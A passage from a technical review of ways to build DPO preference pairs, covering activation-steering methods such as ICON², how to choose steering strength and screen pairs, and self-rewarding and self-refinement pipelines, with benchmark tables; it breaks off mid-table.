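Chen and colleagues describe no such check. But at the strengths they settled on, a reward model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one in 93.5% of pairs, so most of their vectors must have pointed in the right direction.

### First component or average difference

A component can also miss the intended direction altogether, because PCA normally subtracts the average difference before finding the direction of greatest variation, and here the average is what the developer wants. Suppose the three differences are (−3, 4), (0, 4) and (3, 4), so the good prompt always adds 4 to the second activation. After PCA subtracts the average, (0, 4), only the first activation varies. The component is therefore (1, 0) or (−1, 0), at right angles to the intended direction. The sign check then gives zero, which is a useful warning.

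*Representation Engineering* (2023), whose extraction method ICON² follows, helps by reversing the sign of every other difference before running PCA. The differences then average close to zero, so what they share counts as variation, and the component in this example becomes (0, 1) or (0, −1). ICON²'s published equations omit this step, though its code may include it.

The simpler option is to use the average difference as the steering vector. The subtraction fixes its sign. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding this vector brings the bad-prompt activations closer to the good-prompt ones, in mean squared distance, than adding any other single vector. They also tested several kinds of vector on a 7B Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The average difference was the most accurate for all seven.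 It scored 90% on refusal and 64% on survival instinct, compared with 64% and 58% for the first component of the differences.

The proof concerns distances between activations, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence about long answers, so neither shows that ICON² would have done better with average differences. How the vector is computed may also matter less than these examples suggest. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that three kinds of refusal vector acted through largely the same pathways inside a model, though they did not include PCA in the comparison. The average difference is still the better default because it is easier to compute and harder to get wrong.

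The wording of the prompts deserves more attention than the number of instructions. Chen and colleagues compared vectors from 1,000 Alpaca instructions with vectors from the full dataset and found a cosine similarity of 0.9987, where 1 means the same direction. Models trained on 20,000 pairs from each set of vectors had almost equal win rates, 17.88 and 18.01. However, this test kept the system prompts fixed, so it did not measure the effect of their wording.

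Vitenko (2026) varied both the source examples and the text that defined the contrast in *VERS*, a method for shortening mathematical reasoning. Changing the examples gave vectors with cosine similarities between 0.93 and 0.999, while paraphrasing the text lowered the average similarity to 0.754. The choice of contrasting examples can matter too. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built refusal vectors from seven safety datasets and counted how often at least one steering strength could switch an answer between refusing and complying. On one 8B model, the rate ranged from 73% to 99% depending on the dataset.

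### Generating and filtering the instructions

ICON² doesn't need an existing set of queries. A chat model is trained on conversations in a fixed template, which marks where the user's message begins. Chen and colleagues gave the model only the part of the template before the message, and the model continued by writing one. They repeated this to generate a million English instructions and kept 100,000.

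The filter reuses the steering vectors. With h_l(x) for the activations of instruction x at layer l, and u_{c,l} for the vector of criterion c at that layer, the score is

s(x) = max over c of [ average over l of h_l(x) · u_{c,l} ]

The score is high when an instruction's activations point strongly along at least one criterion's vectors. The method then steers the answers with the vectors of the criterion that has the highest value. In Chen and colleagues' examples, a request for sorting code mainly trains helpfulness, and a question about the model number of a company's latest phone mainly trains honesty.

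A weakness of the formula is that it compares raw dot products. If the activations of almost all instructions happen to lie far along the harmlessness vectors, the formula will choose harmlessness for almost all of them, regardless of their content. A developer can reduce this problem by subtracting each criterion's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. With or without this correction, the developer should count how many instructions are assigned to each criterion. *Representation Engineering* cautions more generally that a direction that detects a quality well may control it poorly, and ICON² uses the same vectors for both detection and control.

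### Writing the two answers

While the model writes, ICON² changes the activations z of every token at layers 10 to 20:

z′ = z + αu

The sign of the steering strength α determines whether an answer is labelled chosen or rejected. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for chosen answers and −0.05 for rejected ones, values they picked by scoring sample answers with a reward model.

The effect of these strengths depends on the length of the vector and the layers steered, so a developer who copies a strength from another method also needs to copy its scaling and layers. PCA normally returns a vector of length 1, so α = 0.1 moves each layer's activations by a distance of 0.1. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so these shifts accumulate, to as much as 1.1 over 11 layers if the vectors are well aligned. Bodin and colleagues also used vectors of length 1, but they steered a single layer with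 strengths of up to 12. Vitenko scaled the vector so that, at a strength of 1, it was as long as the activations.

Subtracting a vector doesn't necessarily have the opposite effect of adding it. Vitenko's vector made a 1.7B model check its own reasoning less. Reversing it at a quarter of the usual strength almost doubled the number of paragraphs that expressed doubt, from 28.7 to 53.2 per answer, without a clear change in accuracy. With the vector reversed at full strength, 55% of answers reached the length limit. The rejected answers therefore need to be read separately, even if the chosen ones look fine.

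A fixed vector also pushes every answer the same way, whatever the query. *Representation Engineering* describes a stronger alternative, which runs the current input under two contrasting prompts and steers with the difference between the resulting activations. A data pipeline has to do this extra computation only once.

### Training and results

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 conversations. They then ran DPO for one pass over 98,000 pairs, keeping 2,000 for validation. They set β to 0.1, used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and processed 128 pairs per step, for about 766 steps.

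The ICON² paper compared its pairs with pairs from four other sources. UltraFeedback supplied pairs labelled by GPT-4. For ranking, a reward model picked the best and worst of five sampled answers. For self-rewarding, the model judged its own answers. For self-refinement, the model wrote three answers and then an improved one, which became the chosen answer. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

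| Pairs | Llama 3, LC | Llama 3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2, LC | Qwen2, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 5.59 | 2.7 | 9.95 | 3.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 12.68 | 9.5 | 16.26 | 11.2 |
| Ranking | 16.52 | 13.9 | 17.24 | 15.3 |
| Self-rewarding | 16.02 | 13.5 | 16.46 | 14.7 |
| Self-refinement | 18.38 | 14.2 | 17.39 | 16.2 |
| ICON², general vectors only | 16.07 | 13.4 | 17.24 | 14.9 |
| ICON², three specific criteria | 18.63 | 14.5 | 19.13 | 15.6 |
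| ICON², all four criteria | 23.22 | 16.4 | 20.00 | 17.0 |

The full method scored highest in every column. It raised the length-controlled win rate from 5.59 to 23.22 on Llama 3 and from 9.95 to 20.00 on Qwen2. It beat self-refinement by 4.8 points on AlpacaEval with Llama 3, but by only 0.8 points on Arena-Hard with Qwen2.

The general vectors alone tied with ranking on Qwen2's AlpacaEval score and trailed it slightly in the other three columns, so ICON²'s advantage depends on having several criteria and matching each instruction to one of them. Adding the general standard to the three specific criteria raised Llama 3's length-controlled rate by 4.6 points but its raw win rate by only 1.2, from 15.22 to 16.40. Much of the 4.6-point gain therefore depends on the length correction.

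Chen and colleagues also tried Qwen2.5 models with 3B and 14B parameters, using 10,000 instructions filtered from 30,000. ICON² again came first, but it beat self-refinement by only 0.37 points at 3B (11.43 against 11.06) and 0.31 at 14B (22.61 against 22.30). With 805 test instructions, a score in this range has a margin of error of more than two points, so these results show no real advantage. The lead may have shrunk because of the smaller dataset, the weaker filtering or the newer models.

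### How much of the gain comes from steering

The main results don't show how much steering contributed, because ICON² also uses its own instructions. Chen and colleagues don't specify, in describing the competing methods, which instructions those methods used.

A smaller experiment separates the effect of the choice of instructions from the effect of how the pairs are made. It used sets of 20,000 instructions from each of four sources, chosen either at random or with the ICON² filter. For each set, it compared Llama 3 8B trained on pairs made by steering with the same model trained on pairs made by ranking five sampled answers. Self-Instruct and Tulu V2 are existing collections of instructions. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

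| Instructions | Filtered | Steered pairs | Ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | No | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| Self-Instruct | Yes | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| UltraFeedback | No | 12.8 | 10.4 |
| UltraFeedback | Yes | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Tulu V2 | No | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| Tulu V2 | Yes | 16.8 | 14.2 |
| ICON² | No | 17.1 | 15.0 |
| ICON² | Yes | 18.0 | 16.0 |

Ranked pairs on random UltraFeedback instructions scored 10.4, and the full ICON² method scored 18.0. Switching to ICON²'s instructions accounts for 4.6 points of the 7.6-point difference, filtering them for 1.0, and steering for 2.0. Across the table, better instructions add about 4 points over UltraFeedback, but only 1 to 2 over Tulu V2. Steering adds about 2 points on average. No single two-point gap is convincing with 805 test instructions, but steering scored higher in all eight rows, so the effect is probably real.

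Overlap with the test doesn't seem to explain the benefit of the new instructions. About 0.4% of AlpacaEval's instructions shared a 13-token sequence with the ICON² data, the same proportion as with UltraChat.

Given these results, an easy experiment for anyone with a ranking-based pipeline is to keep the ranking and replace the instructions. In this table, that change alone gave more than twice the benefit of steering.

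Vitenko's results were less favourable to steered pairs. He built two sets of 2,477 pairs to teach Qwen3 8B to reason more briefly. In almost all of them, the rejected answer was a long one that the model had written without steering. The chosen answers were short, and the model wrote them with steering in one set and without it in the other. On 1,000 mathematics questions, DPO shortened the model's answers by 9.7% with steered pairs and 8.5% with unsteered ones, a difference within the margin of error. On a 1.7B model, the steered pairs led to answers 6–11% longer than the unsteered pairs did.

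Ordinary fine-tuning on the shortest steered answers made the 8B model's answers 33% shorter, while fine-tuning on the shortest unsteered ones had almost no effect, so the steered text did contain something to learn. DPO could already get most of its signal from the contrast between short and long unsteered answers. Vitenko aimed for brevity rather than quality and mostly steered only the chosen answers, so this isn't a direct test of ICON², but it does show why every steered dataset needs an unsteered counterpart of the same size.

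### What it costs

Chen and colleagues put the cost of making ICON²'s pairs for Llama 3 8B at $149 (72.4 GPU hours), compared with $210 for self-refinement, $270 for ranking and $287 for self-rewarding. ICON² costs less because it generates two answers per instruction instead of several. If every method used the same number of instructions, each steered answer took about a quarter more GPU time than an ordinary one.

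The total seems to leave out much of the filtering. It includes 8.6 GPU hours for scoring 100,000 instructions, but the filter started with a million. Scoring them all at the same rate would take 86 hours and bring the cost to about $310, more than any alternative. The figures also cover only answers and labels, so they appear to exclude the cost of generating the instructions. The scoring took about 0.3 seconds per instruction, which is slow for a single pass over a short text, so an efficient implementation should be much cheaper. Filtering added only about one point, so a developer with little computing power could skip it.

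The choice of software can affect generation speed more than the steering computation itself. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) used their own package to steer all 28 layers of a 1.5B model. When the model handled many requests at once, steering reduced the number of tokens generated per second by 12.3% for short answers and 6.5% for long ones. On the long answers, two older packages ran at less than a tenth of EasySteer's speed.

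### Steering compared with opposing system prompts

ICON² needs opposing prompts to find its vectors. Chen and colleagues tested having the model write the answers under those prompts without steering, and found that this barely helped. The table shows reward accuracy at three points in training, then the length-controlled win rate.

| Model and pairs | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 600 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
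| Llama 3, before DPO | – | – | – | 5.59 |
| Llama 3, steered | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 16.07 |
| Llama 3, opposing prompts | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 5.90 |
| Qwen2, before DPO | – | – | – | 9.95 |
| Qwen2, steered | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 17.24 |
| Qwen2, opposing prompts | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 9.75 |

When the pairs came from opposing prompts, the models distinguished almost every chosen answer from the rejected one by step 100, after about 12,800 pairs. Yet Llama 3 gained only 0.3 points and Qwen2 lost 0.2. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the superficial traces that each prompt leaves in the answers, such as "I'm happy to help!" from a model prompted to be helpful.

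Xiang and colleagues got the opposite result. With DPO, plain opposing prompts raised the score of their fine-tuned Llama 3 model by 9 points and that of Qwen2 by almost 18. Several differences between the two studies might explain the conflicting results.

One possible difference is the prompts. Xiang and colleagues used a new pair of principles for every query. Chen and colleagues illustrate their argument with "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are an unhelpful assistant", but do not say which prompts they used in the test. The steered models' scores are identical to those for the general vectors in their main results, which suggests they used the long general prompts. If they used one pair of prompts for every instruction, the same trace of those prompts could separate nearly all the answers. Principles that change with the query make such a shortcut harder to find.

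The principles can be simple. Plain opposing prompts raised Llama 3's score by 11 points and Qwen2's by 16, even when a 3B model wrote the principles. Fixed prompts can also work, as they did in RLCD, though not with DPO.

The starting models also differed. Xiang and colleagues' models had been trained on 3 million examples and began with win rates of about 20, compared with 5.59 and 9.95 for Chen and colleagues' models. A stronger model may write better chosen answers when given a good prompt. This can't be the whole explanation, because steered pairs written by Chen and colleagues' weak models raised those models' scores by 7 to 10 points.

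The training settings look too similar to explain much of the difference. Both studies used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a β of 0.1. Xiang and colleagues processed 256 pairs per step and had about 60,000 pairs, compared with 128 and 98,000 in the other study, so one pass over their data would take about 234 steps rather than 766. The instructions also came from different sources.

No study has isolated these differences. Chen and colleagues' test also changed how they produced the contrast and how large it was together. A system prompt applies in full, whereas they set the steering strength low enough to keep the two answers fairly similar. Gentler prompts, such as one asking for a good answer and another for an adequate one, might have left fewer traces. A fair test would use the same model and instructions throughout, compare fixed prompts with query-specific ones, and adjust the steering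 strength until the answers in the steered pairs were about as easy to tell apart as those in the prompted pairs.

A developer can run a small version of that test before choosing a method. A few thousand pairs from query-specific prompts are enough to track reward accuracy over the first hundred steps. If reward accuracy passes 0.95 while answers to new queries don't improve, the prompts are probably leaving a shortcut in the pairs, and gentle activation steering is worth the extra engineering.

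## Choosing steering strength and screening the pairs

Steering strength controls how much the two answers in a pair differ. If it is too low, the answers are about equally good and the preference label is nearly random. If it is too high, the text becomes incoherent, or it stays readable but the answers differ so obviously that the model learns little from the pair during DPO. A developer has to find a strength between these extremes and check a sample of the pairs before training on them.

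### What happens as strength increases

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out how steering strength affects token probabilities in a simplified language model steered with an average difference vector. As strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises, peaks and then falls. Tokens related to the intended quality peak later than the others, so there is a range of strengths in which the model favours those tokens but still spreads probability over many tokens. Above that range, a few tokens take almost all the probability.

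Very strong steering also makes a model ignore its prompt. A transformer rescales its activations before it picks a token, so their direction matters much more than their size. Suppose two prompts produce the activations (3, 4) and (−2, 5), which point 59° apart. Adding the vector (1, 0) at a strength of 50 gives (53, 4) and (48, 5), which are less than 2° apart, so the model will continue both prompts in almost the same way. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered real models towards joy at a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

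Mild steering does much less damage. In the simplified model, when the strength is small, the intended effect grows roughly in proportion to it, while the loss on ordinary text grows with its square. Halving a low strength therefore roughly halves the effect but cuts the damage to a quarter. Experiments on eleven language models mostly matched these predictions, though at some strengths the models produced strings of punctuation.

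Coherence can break down quickly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that a steered 27B Qwen model answered all 313 prompts coherently at a strength of 1, but only 63 at a strength of 3 and 4 at a strength of 5.

### How ICON² set its strengths

ICON² adds its vectors to write the chosen answer and subtracts them to write the rejected one, so it needs two strengths. Chen and colleagues tried six values for each strength on 20,000 instructions and scored the answers with a reward model. The last column of the table shows how often the answer steered at +0.1 scored higher than the negatively steered answer in the same row.

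| Size of strength | Mean reward, vector added | Mean reward, vector subtracted | Pairs won by the +0.1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.435 | 17.229 | 87.2% |
| 0.03 | 17.483 | 17.188 | 89.8% |
| 0.05 | 17.511 | 17.162 | 93.5% |
| 0.1 | 17.624 | 16.213 | 94.8% |
| 0.3 | 17.021 | 15.210 | 99.2% |
| 0.5 | 16.742 | 14.445 | 99.8% |

The chosen answers were steered at a strength of 0.1, which had the highest mean reward. At 0.3 the mean fell to 17.021, below the 17.162 for answers steered mildly in the wrong direction, at −0.05. A developer who assumed that stronger steering is better and paired +0.3 with −0.05 would have had chosen answers that scored lower on average than the rejected ones.

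For the rejected answers, Chen and colleagues picked the mildest negative strength at which the chosen answer won more than 90% of pairs. This was −0.05, where it won 93.5%. Picking the strength with the lowest mean reward would have selected the most damaged text. A strength of −0.03 missed the threshold by only 0.2 points, so a slightly lower threshold would have changed the choice.

Moving from −0.05 to −0.1 would have tripled the average reward gap, from 0.46 to 1.41, but raised the share of pairs won by only 1.3 points. Stronger steering also seems to have harmed the trained model. Across six standard tests, including school mathematics and general knowledge, Chen and colleagues report an average score of 76.9 at −0.05, 74.8 at −0.1 and 68.8 at −0.5. They don't fully describe the set-up, but the figures appear to come from models trained with one strength changed at a time. If so, the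 worst model came from −0.5, the strength with the most reliable labels (99.8% correct according to the reward model).

In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, steering layers 10–20 gave better AlpacaEval results at every strength than steering layers 2–12 or 20–30, and produced the answers with the highest rewards. Qwen2.5 models with 36 and 48 layers were steered at layers 12–24 and 16–32 respectively, again about the middle third.

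This procedure brings outside preferences into a method that is supposed to rely on the model's own. The reward model, ArmoRM, was trained on preference data, and five of its 19 scoring criteria come from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. Its influence is limited because it helped set two strengths and a range of layers but did not label the 98,000 training pairs. Still, if ArmoRM scores a certain style more highly, the strengths that score best will tend to produce that style.

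A developer could go further and screen every pair with the reward model. If its scores contradict 6.5% of the labels, as they did at these strengths, about 6,400 of the 98,000 pairs are suspect. Checking all the pairs would take about three GPU hours, based on the scoring time that Chen and colleagues report for their ranking baseline. But the reward model's preferences would then influence the whole dataset.

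Chen and colleagues also found that 100 instructions were enough to pick the same strengths, which took less than one GPU hour. A sample of 100 is reasonable for comparing mean rewards but too small for the 90% rule. They report that the share of pairs won varied by only about 0.1 percentage points between samples of 100, but chance alone should make a share of 93.5% vary by about 2.5 points. With 1,000 instructions, the expected variation falls to 0.8 points.

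### Finding a strength for another model

A strength that works for one model or type of vector may not work for another. In the *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tests, the best strength for average difference vectors was always 1. For three other kinds of vector, including one from PCA, it was 20 on most models but 2 on Gemma 7B.

A search is therefore necessary, but it can be short. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* describes one with two stages:

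1. Try strengths of 1 to 5 at each of two candidate layers. Score the answers for coherence and for how strongly they show the intended trait, and keep the setting with the strongest trait among those with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100.
2. At that layer, try strengths up to 0.5 higher and lower in steps of 0.1, and choose by the same rule.

The search stops early if a setting scores at least 90 for the trait without falling below the coherence limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly recommend finding the strength at which the text starts to degenerate, then searching only below it.

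The two-stage search tested each setting on five questions, which is too few for building a dataset. The rule also suits only the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, a developer wants the mildest strength that makes it reliably worse, so the positive and negative strengths need separate searches.

If a small change in strength turns the effect fully on or off, changing the number of steered layers may give finer control. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) reports this result, although its method rescales part of the model's attention mechanism instead of adding a vector.

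### Strong steering makes answers more alike

A coherence score applies to one answer at a time, so it can't show that a thousand answers are nearly the same. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They wanted bad answers for training safety classifiers, which flag problems in other models' output. They steered two OLMo-2 models (7B and 32B parameters) towards four faults: unfaithfulness to a source document, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They extracted the vectors in four ways and tried ten strengths.

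Repetitive text compresses more, so the diversity of a set of answers was measured by compressing the whole set. Diversity fell as steering strength increased in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault. Variety of vocabulary within single answers fell less. Answers also mostly got shorter for the 7B model and longer for the 32B one. On a combined score for trait, coherence and vocabulary, the 7B model did significantly better in 8 of 16 comparisons and the 32B model in 2, so the larger model was not a better source of data.

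Deshpande and colleagues then trained classifiers on text from the 7B model. They replaced the bad answers in existing training sets with steered ones or, as a baseline, with answers written in response to a prompt asking for the fault. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random bad answer above a random good one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Fault | Prompted answers | Best steered answers | Original answers | Steered runs that beat prompting |
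|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | 0.620 | 0.697 | 0.768 | 19 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.739 | 0.781 | 0.944 | 8 of 28 |
| Hallucination | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 2 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0.926 | 0 of 28 |

In these 112 runs they steered every layer. They ran another 24 that steered a single layer towards unfaithfulness, and 12 of those beat prompting. Steering beat prompting in only 41 of the 136 configurations. Performance could also drop suddenly as steering strength increased. For hallucination, one kind of vector scored 0.988 at a strength of 0.4 and 0.653 at 0.7.

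The strength of the fault was a poor guide to which data would be useful. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, classifiers tended to be worse when the steered answers showed the fault more strongly. Deshpande and colleagues recommend a combined measure instead, the harmonic mean of the scores for success (how strongly the fault shows), coherence and diversity, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = 3 / (1/s + 1/c + 1/d)

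A low score on any of the three lowers H sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have an arithmetic mean of 0.6 but a harmonic mean of only 0.24, whereas three scores of 0.6 have a harmonic mean of 0.6.

The combined measure was the most consistent predictor of classifier performance, with a positive correlation for all four faults, but it was not always the strongest. For unfaithfulness, its correlation was between 0.10 and 0.27, depending on the measure of diversity, while coherence alone reached 0.60. In the 24 single-layer runs, the combined measure's correlation was much higher, at 0.62 to 0.65.

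These experiments tested classifiers, not DPO, so the success rate of 41 in 136 doesn't apply to DPO. A classifier learns to recognise bad answers, whereas DPO learns from the contrast between two answers to the same prompt, both of which may be steered. Low diversity is still likely to be a problem for DPO, because if the rejected answers share a few phrases, the model can simply learn to avoid those phrases.

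### How large the gap within a pair should be

*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) directly tests the effect of the gap's size, using ordinary sampled answers. The experiment took 200 answers to each prompt, calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards, and marked seven points in the distribution, including the lowest reward, μ − 2σ, μ + 2σ and the highest. It then trained four models on each of the 21 pairings of a higher point with a lower one.

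Training worked best when the rejected answer's reward was at μ − 2σ and the chosen answer's was at μ + 2σ or the maximum. Pairs with very similar rewards gave poor results. Pairing the highest-reward answer with the lowest also did worse, probably because the worst of 200 answers is often a failure that the model would hardly ever repeat.

This matters less with fewer samples. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of 200 answers averages 2.75σ below the mean, while the worst of five averages only 1.16σ below. That helps explain why using the worst of five answers as the rejected one can work well. *Finding the Sweet Spot* suggests this rule, which takes little compute.

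A developer can use the same scale to calibrate steering. Suppose 50 unsteered answers to a prompt have rewards with a mean of 17.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The targets are then about 17.7 for the chosen answer and 16.9 for the rejected one. A steered answer that scores 16.0 is 6.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the negative strength is probably too high. Repeating this for a few hundred prompts would show whether the strengths suit most of them. These targets are a starting point, because no experiment has confirmed that the ideal positions are the same for steered answers.

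The quality of the chosen answer matters more than the reward gap between the chosen and rejected answers. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen answers fixed and varied the gap by changing the rejected ones. Widening the average gap from 1.92 to 3.54 reward points raised the length-controlled win rate from 31.6 to 33.0. In a set with weaker chosen answers, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2. Improving the chosen answers while keeping the gap about the same raised the win rate by 7 to 9 points.

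Other results seem to conflict. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compared models trained on sets of 5,000 pairs whose scores differed by one point, two points, or three or more. Larger gaps gave better models, which the paper attributes to fewer labelling mistakes. By contrast, Qi, Xu and Jin's *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) found that training on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps beat training on the full dataset in more than two thirds of comparisons.

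The two studies measured different gaps. The first used the gap between a judge's scores, so a small gap meant that the label was doubtful. Qi and colleagues used the gap in implicit reward, calculated with a model already trained on preferences. A small gap in implicit reward means that this model still can't easily tell the answers apart. If the label is right, a model can learn a lot from the pair, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model doesn't yet separate.

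That weight does harm if the label is wrong, and selecting pairs with small gaps tends to pick out wrongly labelled ones. Qi and colleagues rank pairs from the lowest gap upwards, so pairs with a negative gap, where the model scores the rejected answer higher, come first. In ICON²'s data, the reward model scored the rejected answer higher in 6.5% of pairs. If the selecting model also gave those pairs a negative gap, they would make up about two thirds of the selected tenth. A developer should therefore remove pairs with doubtful labels before selecting difficult ones.

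These results favour a gap just wide enough to make the label reliable, and ICON² chose −0.05 with the same aim. The right gap in reward points will differ between datasets. *ξ-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO with an adjustable target margin, found that the best margin depends on how widely the gaps in a dataset are spread.

### Checks to run before training

A developer can catch most of these problems by checking about 500 pairs, drawn at random from every criterion or principle in use. One unsteered answer to each prompt is a useful baseline. The checks below are listed in the order to run them, because a failure in an early check can make later results misleading.

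1. Coherence. Read 50 pairs in full. Then count how many of the 1,000 answers hit the length limit, repeat the same phrase several times or trail off into punctuation, and compare the rate with that of the unsteered answers. Count chosen and rejected answers separately. This check comes first because a garbled rejected answer makes the labels look very accurate. If many answers fail, lower the strength on that side.

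2. Label accuracy. Show each pair to a judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Count the label as correct only if the chosen answer wins both times. If it wins both times in 430 of 500 pairs, loses both times in 25 and wins once in 45, then 86% of the labels are confirmed, 5% are probably wrong and 9% are undecided. Calculate these figures for each criterion too, because one reversed steering vector can hide in a good overall average. The judge should be a different model from the one that set the steering strengths, and people should label at least 100 of the pairs. If too many labels fail, raise the negative strength slightly or have the judge screen the whole dataset. A method called CAPS goes further and screens pairs against explicit criteria.

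3. Length and formatting. Find out how often the chosen answer is the longer one. Then train a simple classifier to guess which answer was chosen using only surface features, such as length, the number of list items and headings, and the opening words. Train it on half of the sample and test it on the other half. A score near 50% means that these features reveal little. At 90%, DPO could fit most of the labels without learning anything about quality. The remedy is to drop the most lopsided pairs, reduce the strength or, if the pairs come from opposing prompts, reword the prompts.

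4. Diversity. Put all the rejected answers in one file, compress it and divide the original size by the compressed size. Do the same for the chosen answers and the unsteered ones. A much higher ratio for the steered answers means that they are more repetitive. Long texts tend to compress better, so cut the answers to a common length first, as Deshpande and colleagues did. A list of the 20 most common opening phrases will often show where the repetition is. Lower strengths, more varied prompts or several different vectors should reduce it.

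5. Probability under the unsteered model. Compare the average log-probability per token of all three answers to each prompt, calculated without the steering or any special instructions. Suppose that 95% of the unsteered answers fall between −0.9 and −0.4. If most rejected answers are near −0.7, they are on-policy. If most are near −1.8, they are not. Very high values can also be a warning, because a model finds its own repetitions easy to predict. If the rejected answers fall outside the normal range, reduce the negative strength, generate a new sample and start again from the first check.

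## Letting the model judge or rewrite its own answers

A developer can also make preference pairs without steering, by having a model write ordinary answers and then judge or improve them. If the policy model does all of this itself, the pipeline needs no outside labeller, but any mistake the model makes as a judge goes into its own training data.

### Scoring each answer

The best-known procedure is self-rewarding training, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried on Llama 2 70B. One round goes as follows:

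1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts.
2. The policy model samples four answers to each prompt.
3. The policy model scores every answer from 0 to 5, after a short written justification. It does this three times, and the average is the answer's reward.
4. The answer with the highest reward becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. If the two are equal, the developer drops the prompt.
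5. The policy model trains on the pairs with DPO.

The scoring prompt adds up points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The fourth point goes to an answer that is well organised and clearly written "from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the prompt rewards a certain style.

The model also had some human help in learning to judge. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 example judgements, keeping only judgements whose scores agreed with a human ranking. They discarded some of the examples scored 4 because there were so many. A scale this coarse produces many ties, and averaging three scores breaks some of them.

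The first round produced 3,964 pairs and raised the raw AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 9.9% to 15.4%, and a second round raised it to 20.4%. Mathematics and logical reasoning didn't improve. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) addresses this by making pairs from single reasoning steps. The model judges alternative next steps as it works through a problem, so a pair can show where a solution went wrong, unlike a score for the whole answer.

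*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study, analyses a version with no written judgement at all. An answer's reward is its own log-probability:

r(x, y) = log π(y|x)

Ranking answers by the total log-probability the model gives them takes little compute, but training on that ranking makes probable answers more probable whether or not they are right. The ranking also favours short answers, because every token lowers the total.

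### Comparing answers directly

In pairwise self-judgement, the model sees two answers together and names the better one or declares a tie. It can then separate two answers that would both have scored 4. As in the label-accuracy check, the developer should ask twice, with the order swapped. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, combine the two verdicts like this:

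- If they agree, the shared verdict stands.
- If one is a tie and the other isn't, the decisive one stands.
- If they name different answers, the result is a tie.

Comparing every pair of four answers takes 12 judgements, two for each of the six pairs, the same number as Yuan and colleagues' scoring. For eight answers, comparing every pair takes 56 judgements and scoring takes 24.

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters retrained an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. In one part of the training pipeline, several open models answer each prompt, and an outside judge compares the answers two at a time, using criteria for the subject and a reference answer. The answer with the most wins becomes the chosen one. If the policy model's own answer came third or lower, it becomes the rejected one, which keeps the pair on-policy. Otherwise, the runner-up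 is rejected.

### Rewriting an answer

In self-refinement, the model tries to improve an answer, and the developer marks the rewrite as chosen. As with steering, the label comes from how the answer was made, so it is correct only if the rewrite is better. Self-refinement scored higher than self-rewarding in every column of the ICON² comparison.

SynPO trains a model specifically to rewrite. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, began with 18,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them. They used this seed data to train a copy of the starting model to write a prompt from three keywords. Each round then has five steps:

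1. The prompt writer produces 50,000 new prompts from keywords found in web text.
2. The current model answers the seed prompts, and another copy of the starting model learns to turn those answers into GPT-4 Turbo's. This copy is the response improver.
3. The current model answers the new prompts, and the improver rewrites its answers. The rewrites become the chosen answers.
4. The starting model's answers to the same prompts become the rejected ones. They are on-policy because every round trains the starting model afresh.
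5. A scoring model keeps only the pairs with a large gap, and the starting model trains on them with SimPO, a loss that uses the average log-probability per token and no reference model.

The table compares SynPO with other sources of preference pairs, using SimPO for training in every case. "LC" is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and "AH" is the Arena-Hard win rate.

| Pairs | Mistral 7B, LC | Mistral 7B, AH | Llama 3 8B, LC | Llama 3 8B, AH |
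|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 21.5 | 16.8 | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| Ranking, round 4 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 14.2 | 10.4 |
| Self-rewarding, round 1 | 19.5 | 11.9 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 26.1 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
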